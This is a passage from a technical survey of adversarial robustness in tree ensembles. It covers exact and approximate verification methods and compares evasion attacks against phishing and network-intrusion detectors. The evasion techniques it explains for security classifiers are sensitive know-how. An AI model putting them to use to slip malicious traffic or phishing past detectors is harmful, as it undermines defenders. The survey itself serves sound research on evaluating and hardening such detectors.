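The same calculation gives the adversarial distance. As the budget grows from zero, the lowest margin changes only when a feature can reach another threshold. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore try each gap between the input's features and the thresholds as the budget, from smallest to largest. The first budget that allows the prediction to flip is the exact distance.

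In an artificial example, an ensemble has 100 stumps, each splitting on a different feature and contributing either +0.01 or −0.01 to the margin. For some input, 70 stumps favour the correct class and 30 oppose it, so the margin is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If one of the 70 features crosses its threshold, its stump's contribution changes from +0.01 to −0.01 and the margin drops by 0.02. After 20 crossings the margin is zero, and after 21 it is −0.02. The attacker leaves the other 30 features alone, because moving any of them across its threshold would help the correct class.

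All 21 features can move at once, and L-infinity counts only the largest move. The adversarial distance is therefore the 21st-smallest of the 70 gaps between a feature and its threshold. If the gaps were 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on up to 0.350, the L-infinity distance would be 0.105. The distance would be 21 in L0, 1.155 in L1 and about 0.29 in L2.

The derivative is zero at the original input and on every flat stretch along the way. No single stump matters much either, since the largest effect any one feature can have is a twentieth of the margin. How far the input must move to change the prediction depends on how close its values are to the thresholds set in training.

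Ordinary training on handwritten digits puts many of a tree ensemble's thresholds very close to the pixel values. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the thresholds of normally trained boosted trees that distinguish 2s from 6s, and found many close to 0 or 1. More than 80% of MNIST pixels have exactly one of those values. A threshold just above 0 in effect tests whether a pixel contains any ink. This is probably a good way to tell clean digits apart, but a faint grey smudge is enough to change the result of that test.

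Their exact measurements on naturally trained stumps agree with this. With a budget of 0.3, an ensemble that misclassified 1.7% of the unaltered 2s and 6s had a robust error of 99.9%. That budget is large, but it does not turn a black pixel white, and a person could still read most of the digits. With a smaller budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, the stumps' fragility varied by task. Robust error was 53.7% for telling 30 km/h from 70 km/h speed-limit signs, where ordinary error was already 11.3%, but only 9.9% for telling a 100 km/h sign from a roadworks sign.

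### When the changes share one budget

The calculation for stumps works because an L-infinity budget limits the change to each feature separately. An L1 or L2 budget limits the combined change, so changing one feature more leaves less of the budget for the others.

Wang and colleagues proved that this makes exact verification of stump ensembles NP-complete in L1, L2 and every other norm between L0 and L-infinity. Their proof starts from the knapsack problem, which is to choose items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item becomes a feature with one stump. The item's weight determines how far the feature is from its threshold, and its value is how much the margin falls when the feature crosses it. An attack within the budget then corresponds to a set of items that has enough total value and stays within the weight limit.

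Three features are enough to show the difficulty. Let the margin be 0.9 and the L1 budget 0.10:

| Feature | Gap to threshold | Fall in margin if crossed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Moving feature A lowers the margin most per unit of distance, but it leaves only 0.04 of the budget, which is too little to move B or C, so the margin stays at 0.2. Moving B and C instead uses the whole budget and lowers the margin to −0.1. An attacker can try every combination of three features, but hundreds of features have too many combinations to try. An L-infinity budget of 0.06 would let all three features cross their thresholds at once.

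The 100-stump example avoids this problem because its stumps all have the same effect, so the attacker crosses the nearest thresholds. L0 is also easy because distance doesn't matter there. The attacker finds the largest fall in the margin that each feature can cause and changes the features with the largest falls. For the norms in between, Wang and colleagues divide the budget into small units and build a table of the lowest margin reachable with each amount, adding one feature at a time. Rounding always favours the attacker, so the result is a valid lower bound on the margin but may be slightly too low.

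### Full ensembles as graphs

In a deeper tree, a leaf depends on several features at once, so the search can no longer handle each feature separately, even in L-infinity. The crude bound described earlier, the sum of each tree's lowest score within the budget, still applies. It loses little accuracy for stumps. On five of Andriushchenko and Hein's eight two-class datasets, it gave the same robust error for naturally trained stumps as the exact calculation, and on the other three it was too high by about two percentage points or less. For boosted trees of depth 4 trained on 2s and 6s, however, it certified none of the test images at a budget of 0.3, although exact search found about 10% of them safe.

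The bound is too low when the worst leaves of different trees require incompatible inputs. Suppose the lender adds a third tree, C, which fits a quirk in the data and gives −2 if debt is below 0.46 and +1 otherwise. The applicant's margin rises from +5 to +6. Within the earlier L-infinity budget of 0.04, Tree A can again fall to −2 while Tree B stays at +3, and Tree C can fall to −2 because debt can go down to 0.44. These add up to −1, so the bound can't rule out a refusal. But Tree A gives −2 only if debt is at least 0.50, and Tree C gives −2 only if it is below 0.46. No applicant can meet both conditions, so the lowest reachable margin is −2 + 3 + 1 = +2.

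Chen and colleagues track such contradictions with a graph. It has a node for each leaf, from any tree, whose box lies at least partly within the budget. Two leaves are linked if their boxes overlap, meaning that some input reaches both. The boxes of leaves in the same tree never overlap, so those leaves are never linked. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another. In an ensemble of K trees, a clique of K leaves therefore contains exactly one leaf from each tree.

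Every such clique is a combination of leaves that a single input within the budget can reach. This is because boxes with parallel sides all share a point whenever every pair of them overlaps. Other shapes may not, as the three sides of a triangle meet in pairs but have no point common to all three. To see why boxes do, take the interval that starts furthest to the right along any one feature. Every other interval overlaps it and so must extend past its starting point, which means they all contain the values just beyond that point. The same holds for every feature, which gives a point inside all the boxes. An L-infinity budget is itself a box around the input, so the shared point can also lie within the budget.

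Finding the lowest margin then means finding the clique with the lowest total score. With few features, this is feasible even for a large ensemble. If each of K trees has at most n leaves and there are d features, the time grows no faster than the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, n^K is the 8^100 mentioned earlier, but with two features (2Kn)^d is 1,600², or about 2.6 million. For a digit image with 784 pixels, both bounds are too large to be useful.

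For larger problems, Chen and colleagues compute a bound that improves in stages. They divide the trees into small groups, often pairs, and list all cliques within each group. Each clique becomes a new node. Its box is the overlap of its leaves' boxes, and its score is the sum of their scores. Adding up the lowest score in each group gives a bound that accounts for all contradictions within groups but ignores those between them. Merging the groups into larger ones tightens the bound, which becomes exact once all the trees are in one group. The algorithm can stop at any stage and still give a valid bound.

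How much a merge helps depends on which trees it joins. In the lender's ensemble, merging Trees A and C leaves three combinations, with scores of +3, 0 and −1. Adding Tree B's +3 to the lowest gives +2, which proves the applicant safe. Merging A and B instead leaves a lowest score of +1, and adding Tree C's −2 gives −1, the same total as without a merge.

To turn this test into a lower bound on the adversarial distance, Chen and colleagues search for the largest budget at which it still proves the input safe, halving the remaining range ten times. They compared the average bound with the average exact distance, which they computed with the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian's group. A selection of their results for boosted trees, in L-infinity with features scaled to run from 0 to 1, shows how the two compare:

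| Model | Trees | Exact distance | Lower bound | Time for exact search | Time for bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Web spam | 100 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 300 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Digits 0–9 | 200 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 6 min | 5.1 s |
| Digits 0–9, robustly trained | 200 | 0.264 | 0.253 | 10 min | 12.6 s |

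Across nine datasets and two ways of training, the bound was between 66% and 100% of the exact distance. Computing the bound was more than 3,000 times faster than computing the exact distance on the particle-physics data, but only a few times faster on some small models. The percentages are approximate for the slowest cases, including the last three rows of the table, because exact search was run on only 50 inputs in those cases, while the bound was computed on 500.

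The robustly trained digit model classified 98% of unaltered test images correctly, and the method certified that its robust accuracy is at least 78% at a budget of 0.2. For the ordinary digit model, the average distance of 0.011 is less than three grey levels out of 255.

Chen and colleagues also ran only the first step of branch and bound, which lets all the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. On the robust digit model, this gave an average lower bound of 0.019, compared with a true average of 0.264, and took almost as long as exact search. Fractional values allow a tree to be partly in one leaf and partly in another, which evidently removes most of the limits on an attacker.

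### Veritas and later verifiers

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, criticised the merging method on three counts. It has few stages, each much harder than the last. It merges trees whether or not this will improve the bound. And unless it runs to the end, it produces no adversarial example, so a user whose input fails the test doesn't know whether the model is vulnerable or the bound is too loose. In the version published in 2021, they add that merging in practice stalls after two or three levels.

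The program Veritas builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time, always extending the most promising one. It ranks a partial combination by its score so far plus the most damaging score each remaining tree could add, counting only leaves that overlap the partial combination's box. This estimate never understates the possible damage, so the first completed combination is the worst case.

For the lender's applicant, the search needs only one step. If it starts with Tree A's −2 leaf, debt must be at least 0.50. Tree B can then give only +3 and Tree C only +1, so the estimate is −2 + 3 + 1 = +2. If it starts with Tree A's +2 leaf, the estimate is 2 + 3 − 2 = +3. Both estimates are positive, so no applicant within the budget is refused.

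On larger ensembles, Veritas can stop early and still report a lower and an upper bound on the margin. The lower bound is the lowest estimate among the unfinished combinations. For the upper bound, Veritas runs a different kind of search that gives less weight to the remaining trees and so favours nearly complete combinations. This search may miss the worst combination, but it finishes some combination quickly. If that combination has a negative margin, any input in its box is an adversarial example.

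Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the merging method on 1,260 pairs of a digit and a wrong label, using a boosted ensemble of 50 trees of depth 5. Veritas proved its distance optimal in 99% of cases. It also reached the merging method's best margin bound faster in 98% of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. But the distance it reported was better in only 15.5% of cases and the same in the rest. On this fairly small ensemble, the older method's bound was usually already right, and Veritas mainly added speed and proof that the answer was exact.

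With more than two classes, these verifiers usually compare the correct class with one other class at a time. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, show that a naive use of this approach can give incorrect results. This can happen in a targeted attack. A change to a 5 may raise the score for "3" above the score for "5", but the model will not answer "3" if the score for "8" is higher still. Comparing pairs is sound when the attacker wants any wrong answer, because the attack succeeds if any other class scores higher than the correct one.

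In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues changed the models instead of the search. They train ensembles whose trees have widely separated thresholds on any shared feature, so that one small change to a feature cannot affect two trees. This removes the contradictions that make verification hard, so L-infinity robustness can be checked in polynomial time. On images of clothing, their verifier was about 10 times faster than existing ones for small ensembles and more than 400 times faster for ensembles of 125 trees.

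Most published verification times are for boosted trees, and random forests seem to be harder to verify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that most kinds of forest took roughly ten times as long as boosted ensembles, though it is unclear how much of the difference came from the depth and number of the trees. *OC-space*, a 2026 conference paper, treats all such verification tasks as searches through the set of reachable leaf combinations. The search takes time linear or quadratic in the size of that set, but the set can be exponentially large.

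### How many pixels have to move

Exact distances in two norms suggest that small changes also add up in a trained ensemble of full trees. For the 1,000 boosted trees that tell 2s from 6s, the average distances given earlier were 0.064 in L-infinity and 0.721 in L1. A change that moves k pixels by at most 0.064 each has an L1 size of at most 0.064k, so k must be at least 0.721/0.064, or about 11, to reach 0.721. The smallest L-infinity attack on a typical image therefore has to move about eleven pixels or more. This is approximate because it treats the averages as if they belonged to one image.

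Individual pixels can matter too. Chen and colleagues used their verifier to calculate how far each pixel of a digit could change, with all others fixed, before the prediction might flip. In the naturally trained model, they could guarantee only a small safe range for some pixels. The robustly trained model had far fewer such pixels. These ranges are lower bounds, so a small range doesn't prove that a small change to that pixel would flip the prediction. In the 2-against-6 ensemble, changing a single pixel by 0.064 would fall far short of the average L1 distance, and on a typical image an attack with changes that small works only because many pixels cross their thresholds together.

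## Phishing and network classifiers: when the attack method decides the answer

Exact search needs a complete copy of the model and can take an hour per input on a large ensemble, so most people who test a fraud or malware filter run a faster attack instead. For tree ensembles, the distance such an attack finds can be many times the true minimum.

*SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a proposed defence for intrusion-detection systems, adds XGBoost and LightGBM to a pool of other models partly because gradient directions computed against trees are "largely uninformative". That is true, but it is an example of gradient masking, which hinders only attackers who need the model's gradients. Other attackers can use the predicted labels, the leaves, or a smoothed copy of the trees.

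### Attacks that use only labels

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, designed an attack that needs nothing but the predicted label. It picks a direction θ and measures how far the input must move in that direction before the label changes:

g(θ) = smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀,

where x₀ is the original input, y₀ its correct label and f the classifier. To compute g, the attack steps outwards until the label changes and then halves the last interval repeatedly. The label jumps, but g usually changes gradually as the direction turns. The attack can therefore turn the direction slightly at random, measure the distance again, and estimate which way of turning shortens it.

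The attack found adversarial examples for a boosted ensemble that classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly. Their average L2 distance from the original images was 0.61 after about 5,000 queries and 0.55 after 32,000. Cheng and colleagues concluded that boosted trees are vulnerable, though their attack could not show how vulnerable they are.

The search can get stuck on the lender's applicant, who has debt of 0.48 and missed payments of 0.10. If it starts by raising missed payments alone, the label changes at 0.30, an L-infinity distance of 0.20. If the direction then turns slightly, so that debt rises by 0.01 while missed payments rise by 0.20, the distance is still 0.20, because debt reaches only 0.49 and its threshold is 0.50. The distance shrinks only when debt rises more than a tenth as fast as missed payments. Smaller turns bring no improvement, so the search stops at 0.20, although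 the true distance is 0.05.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, measured how much the starting direction matters by running a later version of the attack on a single digit image from many random starts. The final L2 distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55 against a neural network but from 0.5 to 1.5 against boosted trees, so one unlucky run on the trees could overstate the distance threefold. To reduce this error, they keep a pool of directions, drop the worst ones and draw new ones near the best. On boosted trees, this cut the average distance from 0.952 to 0.722 for digits and from 0.169 to 0.103 for the HIGGS particle-physics data, a larger improvement than on neural networks.

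On the "2" against "6" task, Chen and colleagues ran Cheng's attack on the ordinary boosted trees and found an average L-infinity distance of 0.168, while exact search gave the true average of 0.064. For their robustly trained ensemble, the attack gave 0.406 and exact search 0.315. The attack therefore overstated the ordinary model's robustness by a factor of 2.6 and the robust model's by 1.3, which made the defence look half as effective as it was. On a four-tree ensemble for breast-cancer data, the two methods nearly agreed, at 0.215 and 0.201. Because the error varies this much between models, no single correction factor would fix the label-only figures.

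### Changing one leaf at a time

An attacker who has access to the trees can avoid most of these traps. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes an attack that searches over combinations of leaves, one from each tree, instead of over individual inputs. It starts from the leaves that any misclassified input reaches. At each step, it looks at combinations that differ in one tree's leaf, that some input can reach, and that still give the wrong label. It moves to the one whose box of inputs is closest to the original input, and stops when no such change brings it closer.

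For the lender's applicant, the search starts again where the label-only search got stuck, with missed payments at 0.30. Both trees give −1 there. Switching Tree A to its −2 leaf, which requires debt of at least 0.50, brings the total to −3. Tree B stays on its current leaf, which requires missed payments of at least 0.15, so the closest input that reaches both leaves has debt of 0.50 and missed payments of 0.15. This single change of leaf reaches the true distance of 0.05.

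Trying every leaf of every tree at each step would be slow. Zhang and colleagues proved that only some trees matter, namely those with a leaf box whose edge touches the current point, because no other tree prevents the point from moving closer. They also start from 20 random points and add noise when the search stalls. Their average L-infinity distances for ordinary boosted trees include these:

| Model | Label-only (Sign-OPT) | Label-only (HopSkipJump) | Random search (Cube) | Leaf search | Exact |
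|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| 2 against 6 | 0.480 | 0.277 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.065 |
| Digits 0–9 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Web spam | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| HIGGS | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Leaf search took 0.24 seconds per image on the ten-digit model, compared with more than six minutes for exact search. On HIGGS it took 0.036 seconds, compared with 52 minutes. It was also faster than the label-only and random attacks on these five models, and its distances were closer to the exact ones. They were still about 50% too large for 2s and 6s, and twice the exact distance for all ten digits. Leaf search did better on random forests, where it matched the exact L2 distance on the ten digits to three decimal places.

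The label-only attacks did worst on images. Sign-OPT's average L2 distance for the ten-digit model was 1.20, compared with a true average of 0.043. Random search was much better there but gave more than twice the true distance on the small breast-cancer dataset, so it isn't a safe default either.

### Smoothing the trees

A third approach gives the attacker gradients after all, by attacking a copy of the model that has them. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace each node's yes-or-no test with a gradual one. An input with value x at a node with threshold t goes partly down both branches, and the share that takes the upper branch is

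sigmoid((x − t) / (τσ)),

where σ is the feature's standard deviation and τ is a "temperature" that sets how gradual the change is. A leaf's weight is the product of the shares along its path, and the smoothed tree's output is the weighted sum of its leaf scores.

With the lender's debt threshold of 0.50 and τσ = 0.01, the upper branch gets 12% of the weight at a debt of 0.48 and 27% at 0.49, so an attacker following the slope learns that raising debt helps. With τσ = 0.001, the share is about two in a billion at 0.48 and still under one in ten thousand at 0.49, so the copy is nearly as flat as the original. But if the temperature is too high, the copy no longer resembles the model, and inputs that fool the copy may not fool the model. The best temperature varied fourfold across three datasets.

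The smoothing attack is fast, but it misses some adversarial examples. On data about German credit applicants, where each feature could move past up to a fifth of the ranked training values, it reduced an XGBoost model's accuracy from 75% to 42% in a third of a second. A genetic algorithm reduced it to 25% but took 90 seconds. Adding random noise to one feature at a time helped the smoothing attack reduce accuracy to 36%, because even the smoothed surface has flat stretches and misleading slopes.

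### The same few features

Adversarial examples for the same ensemble tend to change the same small set of features. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) used exact search to generate 10,000 examples each for a digit model and a web-spam model. For each model, fewer than a tenth of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

They used this regularity to speed up later attacks. After a few hundred examples, they picked the features that changed most often and froze the rest. A node that tests a frozen feature always sends the input the same way, so they could delete the node and its unused branch. Any adversarial example for the smaller ensemble also fools the full one. The chosen subset contained 17% of the features on average, but was enough to find an adversarial example for about 90% of the inputs that had one. The search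 ran nine times faster on average.

This fits the ICML reviewer's suspicion that boosted trees are fragile because they depend on few pixels, although a 17% subset would still contain about 130 of a digit's 784 pixels, enough for many small changes to add up. Cascioli and colleagues also found forests harder to attack than XGBoost, but they mean that the search for adversarial examples took longer, not that the examples were further from the original inputs.

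### One model, two verdicts

Rajhans and Khawarev tested a random forest and XGBoost on four security datasets. The first has 48 features for each of 10,000 web addresses, half of them phishing sites. The other three contain records of network traffic: UNSW-NB15, with 43 features; NF-ToN-IoT, which covers internet-connected devices, with 10 features; and HIKARI-2021, which covers encrypted traffic, with 83 features. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and allowed the attacker to change each by up to 0.30.

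Their robustness index is the average accuracy as the L-infinity budget rises from zero to that limit:

RI = (1/0.30) ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, with ε from 0 to 0.30.

They approximate the integral from ten budgets. A model whose accuracy fell in a straight line from 98% to zero would score 0.49.

Each model was tested against three attacks. ZOO changes each feature slightly in turn, estimates a slope from the change in loss, and then moves every feature according to the sign of its slope. HopSkipJump searches along the decision boundary using only the model's predicted labels. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that increase the loss.

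| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
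| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On phishing, ZOO alone would suggest that XGBoost is almost impossible to fool and safer than the forest. The Square Attack results reverse both conclusions. Attacks that don't use gradients can also be weak. On UNSW-NB15, the forest scored 0.844 under HopSkipJump but 0.184 under Square Attack. A better search could only lower the Square Attack scores.

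ZOO failed because it estimates slopes by comparing scores at two very close inputs. The lender's scores at debt of 0.48 and 0.4801 are the same, so the estimated slope is zero. The same happens for every feature unless a threshold lies within that tiny step. A wider step of 0.02 would detect the drop at 0.50, but the estimate would then depend on the width of the step. A lack of queries doesn't explain the failure, since ZOO used about 980 per input on phishing at each budget, while Square Attack used 150.

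When Rajhans and Khawarev raised the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200, XGBoost's phishing score did not change, while the forest's fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.820. They attribute the difference to averaging, which they think makes a forest's boundary smoother. But a forest's output, like XGBoost's, is constant between thresholds. The forest's trees were also deeper on this task, with up to 12 levels against 6 for XGBoost, so a small step may have had more thresholds to cross. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

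ZOO moved inputs far enough to cross the trees' thresholds, but in nearly random directions. Rajhans and Khawarev also computed TreeSHAP values, which divide a tree ensemble's prediction into contributions from each feature. These values shifted considerably even when XGBoost's label stayed the same. TreeSHAP values depend only on which side of each threshold an input lies, so the altered inputs must have left their original leaves. An attack that never changes a label could therefore mislead an analyst who relies on such explanations to investigate alerts.

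Attacks that estimate gradients can succeed against trees. Castiglione and colleagues tested an attack that averages score differences over many random perturbations, and it lowered XGBoost's accuracy on an income dataset from 85% to 1%. Presumably its perturbations were wide enough to cross the trees' thresholds regularly.

### Retraining on the attack's own examples

Rajhans and Khawarev then tried retraining each model as a defence. They altered training examples with Square Attack at the full budget of 0.30 and added them to the training set, enlarging it by a quarter.

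XGBoost gained most on phishing, where its Square Attack index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 while its ordinary accuracy fell by 0.001. On UNSW-NB15 its index rose by only 0.075, but it also improved against the other two attacks, so the improvement was not limited to one attack. The forest's index on that dataset rose from 0.184 to 0.340, which is still poor, as its accuracy was only 7% at the largest budget.

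The phishing forest worsened from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that the altered examples were too extreme for a model that was already moderately robust, and that a smaller budget would have suited it better. Chance may also have contributed, since the untreated forest scored 0.793 in the main comparison and 0.769 here, a difference about half as large as the reported loss.

### What the scores leave open

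The main scores come from single runs on 300 test inputs, or 120 for HopSkipJump. Rajhans and Khawarev used five random seeds only to measure the gap between XGBoost's scores under ZOO and Square Attack. The average gap was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. ZOO's failure against XGBoost is therefore well established, but small differences between XGBoost and the forest are not.

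The study cannot rank trees against neural networks because it ran no attack on both. On phishing, a small network scored 0.610 under the fast gradient sign method, better than XGBoost's 0.362 under a different attack. The network may also have faced a weak attack. A ten-step gradient attack did less damage than the single-step one because each step moved a feature by only 0.01, so the attack could cover at most a third of the largest budget. With steps of 0.10 on UNSW-NB15, it lowered the network's index to 0.674, compared with 0.713 under the single-step attack.

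More basically, many of the altered inputs could not exist. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as taking two or three values, such as whether an address has some property. A yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so changing it from 0 to 1 moves it at least two standard deviations. Changing a three-valued feature with equally spaced values moves it at least one. The budget was 0.30 standard deviations. If the description holds for all 48 features, no real change to a web address fits within that budget, and every successful attack on the phishing models used values like 0.9 that no address can produce. A real phisher would have to change a few features completely rather than many slightly, which L0 measures better.

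The network data raise similar doubts. The researchers coded text fields in UNSW-NB15, such as the protocol, as whole numbers, so fractional values are meaningless. The attacks also ignored the constraints between byte and packet counts. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge the problem. Their scores describe how the learned functions behave near real data, which matters for theory, but they are much weaker evidence of what an intruder could do.

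### Where the library puts the threshold

Fractional changes also mean that part of XGBoost's weakness on phishing may come from a programming convention. If a feature takes only the values 0 and 1, any threshold above 0 and up to 1 separates the training data equally well. The algorithms of Chen and colleagues and scikit-learn, the usual library for random forests, use the midpoint between neighbouring observed values. By default, XGBoost sorts values into bins and takes its thresholds from the bin edges, which can coincide with observed values.

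Within a budget of 0.30 standard deviations, a yes-or-no feature can move by at most 0.15, which is never enough to cross a threshold of 0.5. But if the threshold is exactly 1, XGBoost sends a value of 1 to the upper branch and 0.99 to the lower one, so even the smallest reduction changes the branch. Two ensembles could therefore classify every possible web address identically and still have very different robustness indices. ZOO would miss the weakness at a threshold of 1 because it tests each feature by raising it slightly, and a value raised from 1 stays on the same branch.

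This is conjecture, as no published experiment seems to have tested it, but some results fit. XGBoost trailed the forest by 0.431 under Square Attack on phishing, but by no more than 0.054 on NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, where most features are measurements or counts. Retraining added inputs with in-between values, which allowed thresholds to move into the gaps, and brought XGBoost almost level with the forest. The UNSW-NB15 results fit less well, since the forest did worse than XGBoost there. The two models also differ in much besides their thresholds.

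Designers of robust trees already consider where thresholds are placed. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds observed values shifted by the attacker's budget to the list of candidate thresholds. When Andriushchenko and Hein trained trees to withstand changes of 0.3 on digits, nearly all the thresholds ended up between 0.3 and 0.7, where a change of that size can't push a fully black or white pixel across them. But robust training can also change which features a tree uses, so neither result isolates the effect of placement. A direct test would be to move every threshold in a trained XGBoost model to the midpoint between the nearest observed values and repeat the attack. The model's predictions on its training data would stay the same, so any gain in robustness would come from the placement alone.

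## Intrusion detection: a case where trees held and neural networks failed

Rajhans and Khawarev let their attacker change every column of a traffic record, including those no intruder controls. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, allowed changes only to features that an intruder could plausibly influence. Under this restriction, a random forest and XGBoost kept detecting almost every attack, even when the allowed changes were large enough to make a convolutional network miss most of them.

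### The detectors and their data

The detectors classify flows. A flow summarizes one connection between two computers, with details such as how long it lasted and how many packets went each way. Zaro's flows come from CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity that covers 40 hours of ordinary and malicious traffic. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists faults in the original release, including duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows and wrong labels. Researchers have since repaired the software that turns packets into flows and rerun it on the raw traffic. Zaro used a corrected release and removed another 384,774 flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates, which left 1.7 million.

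Each flow has 82 numeric features. These exclude addresses, port numbers and timestamps, so a detector can't memorise which machine attacked and when. The malicious flows belong to six families: single-source denial of service, distributed denial of service, port scans, password guessing, botnet traffic and attacks on websites.

Zaro trained four detectors to separate these flows from ordinary traffic. The forest has 100 trees and XGBoost has 300, up to eight levels deep. The other two are small neural networks. The 1D convolutional network slides small filters along the row of features. The FT-Transformer, which is designed for tabular data, turns each feature into a vector and combines the vectors using attention.

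Zaro compared the detectors at the same false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything is impossible to evade. Each detector's alarm threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary flows in a validation set exceeded it. An attack succeeds if it lowers a malicious flow's score below that threshold. Zaro repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which changed the data split and the models' starting points. Before any attack, all four detectors caught at least 99.9% of malicious flows.

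### What the attacker may change

The attacker may alter 42 of the 82 features, mainly the number, size and timing of the packets its own machine sends. The other 40 stay fixed and describe the server's replies, the protocol, the control flags in packet headers and a few connection settings. This gives the attacker slightly more control than it would really have, because some of the 42 are totals or averages over the whole connection and so depend partly on the server's replies.

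The budget is an L-infinity limit, but in units that need some explanation. Zaro first compresses each feature with a logarithm and then standardises it:

z = (sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|) − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logged feature in the training data. Moving z by ε multiplies or divides 1 + |x| by exp(εσ). Across the 42 features, the median factor is 1.18 at a budget of 0.05, 1.9 at 0.2 and 5.0 at 0.5. A typical feature with the value 99 could therefore end up anywhere between about 52 and 189 at a budget of 0.2, or between 19 and 499 at 0.5. Zaro thinks an intruder could plausibly manage changes of the first size and treats 0.5 as a stress test.

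### Four detectors under attack

Zaro attacked the networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent, using their own gradients. Zaro also attacked all four detectors with SimBA, a black-box attack that moves one feature at a time up or down by the full budget and keeps the change if the score falls. SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's allowed range, so it can miss values between two thresholds that would lower the score. For the tree ensembles, Zaro therefore added a search that tries values just below and just above the thresholds within the budget.

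Last came exact search with the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian's group, restricted to the same 42 features. The table gives the percentage of malicious flows that each model still detected:

| Attack | Budget | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| White-box gradient | 0.2 | – | – | 97.0 | 98.7 |
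| SimBA | 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| Threshold search | 0.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 | – | – |
| Exact search, certified | 0.2 | 99.8 | 100.0 | – | – |
| White-box gradient | 0.5 | – | – | 22.0 | 82.4 |
| SimBA | 0.5 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 18.7 | 66.7 |
| Threshold search | 0.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | – | – |
| Exact search, certified | 0.5 | 98.8 | 99.3 | – | – |

At 0.2, the budget Zaro considers realistic, all four models stayed above 90%. Those averages count every flow equally. If each attack family counts equally instead, the convolutional network falls to 84.7% and the transformer to 88.4%, while both tree ensembles stay above 99%. The networks were weakest on botnet traffic and attacks on websites, which have few test flows.

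The networks collapsed at 0.5 because the changes were well chosen, not just because of their size. Random changes of the same size left the convolutional network at 96.7%. SimBA left it at between 7.1% and 31.5%, depending on the training run, and even the highest figure was far below the trees' results.

A random split can put nearly identical flows from one attack session into both the training and the test data, which makes detection look too easy. Zaro therefore repeated part of the experiment, using the earliest 70% of each family for training and the latest 30% for testing. At budgets up to 0.2, the forest still detected 98.5% and XGBoost 98.2%, compared with 80.3% for the convolutional network. This run did not include the transformer or exact search.

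Zaro mainly asked whether robustness to altered versions of known attacks predicts detection of new ones. The robustness did not carry over to attack families absent from training, where average detection fell to 76.2% for the forest and 40.2% for XGBoost.

### Why gradient masking cannot explain the trees' scores

Both ensembles still scored 99.9% or higher, even at a budget of 0.5, when gradient attacks were computed on a separate neural network and transferred to the trees. Those scores alone would be weak evidence of robustness, because gradient masking could have produced them.

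Exact search uses no gradients, so its proofs that no evasion exists within the budget hold against any attack. Zaro ran it on up to 200 flows per family and seed, or roughly 20,000 searches across both models and both budgets. It found 55 real evasions and left 49 cases undecided because time ran out or the solver's answer did not evade the actual model. Undecided cases count as successful attacks in the certified figures. Counting them as failed attacks would raise the forest's figure from 98.8% to 99.3% at a budget of 0.5, and XGBoost's from 99.3% to 99.7%.

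At 0.2, the threshold search brought XGBoost down to 99.7%, below the certified 100.0%. This can't happen if both methods cover the same flows and changes, so the two runs must have differed, perhaps in the averaging or in how values were treated after each change. The 0.3-point gap doesn't affect the comparison with the networks.

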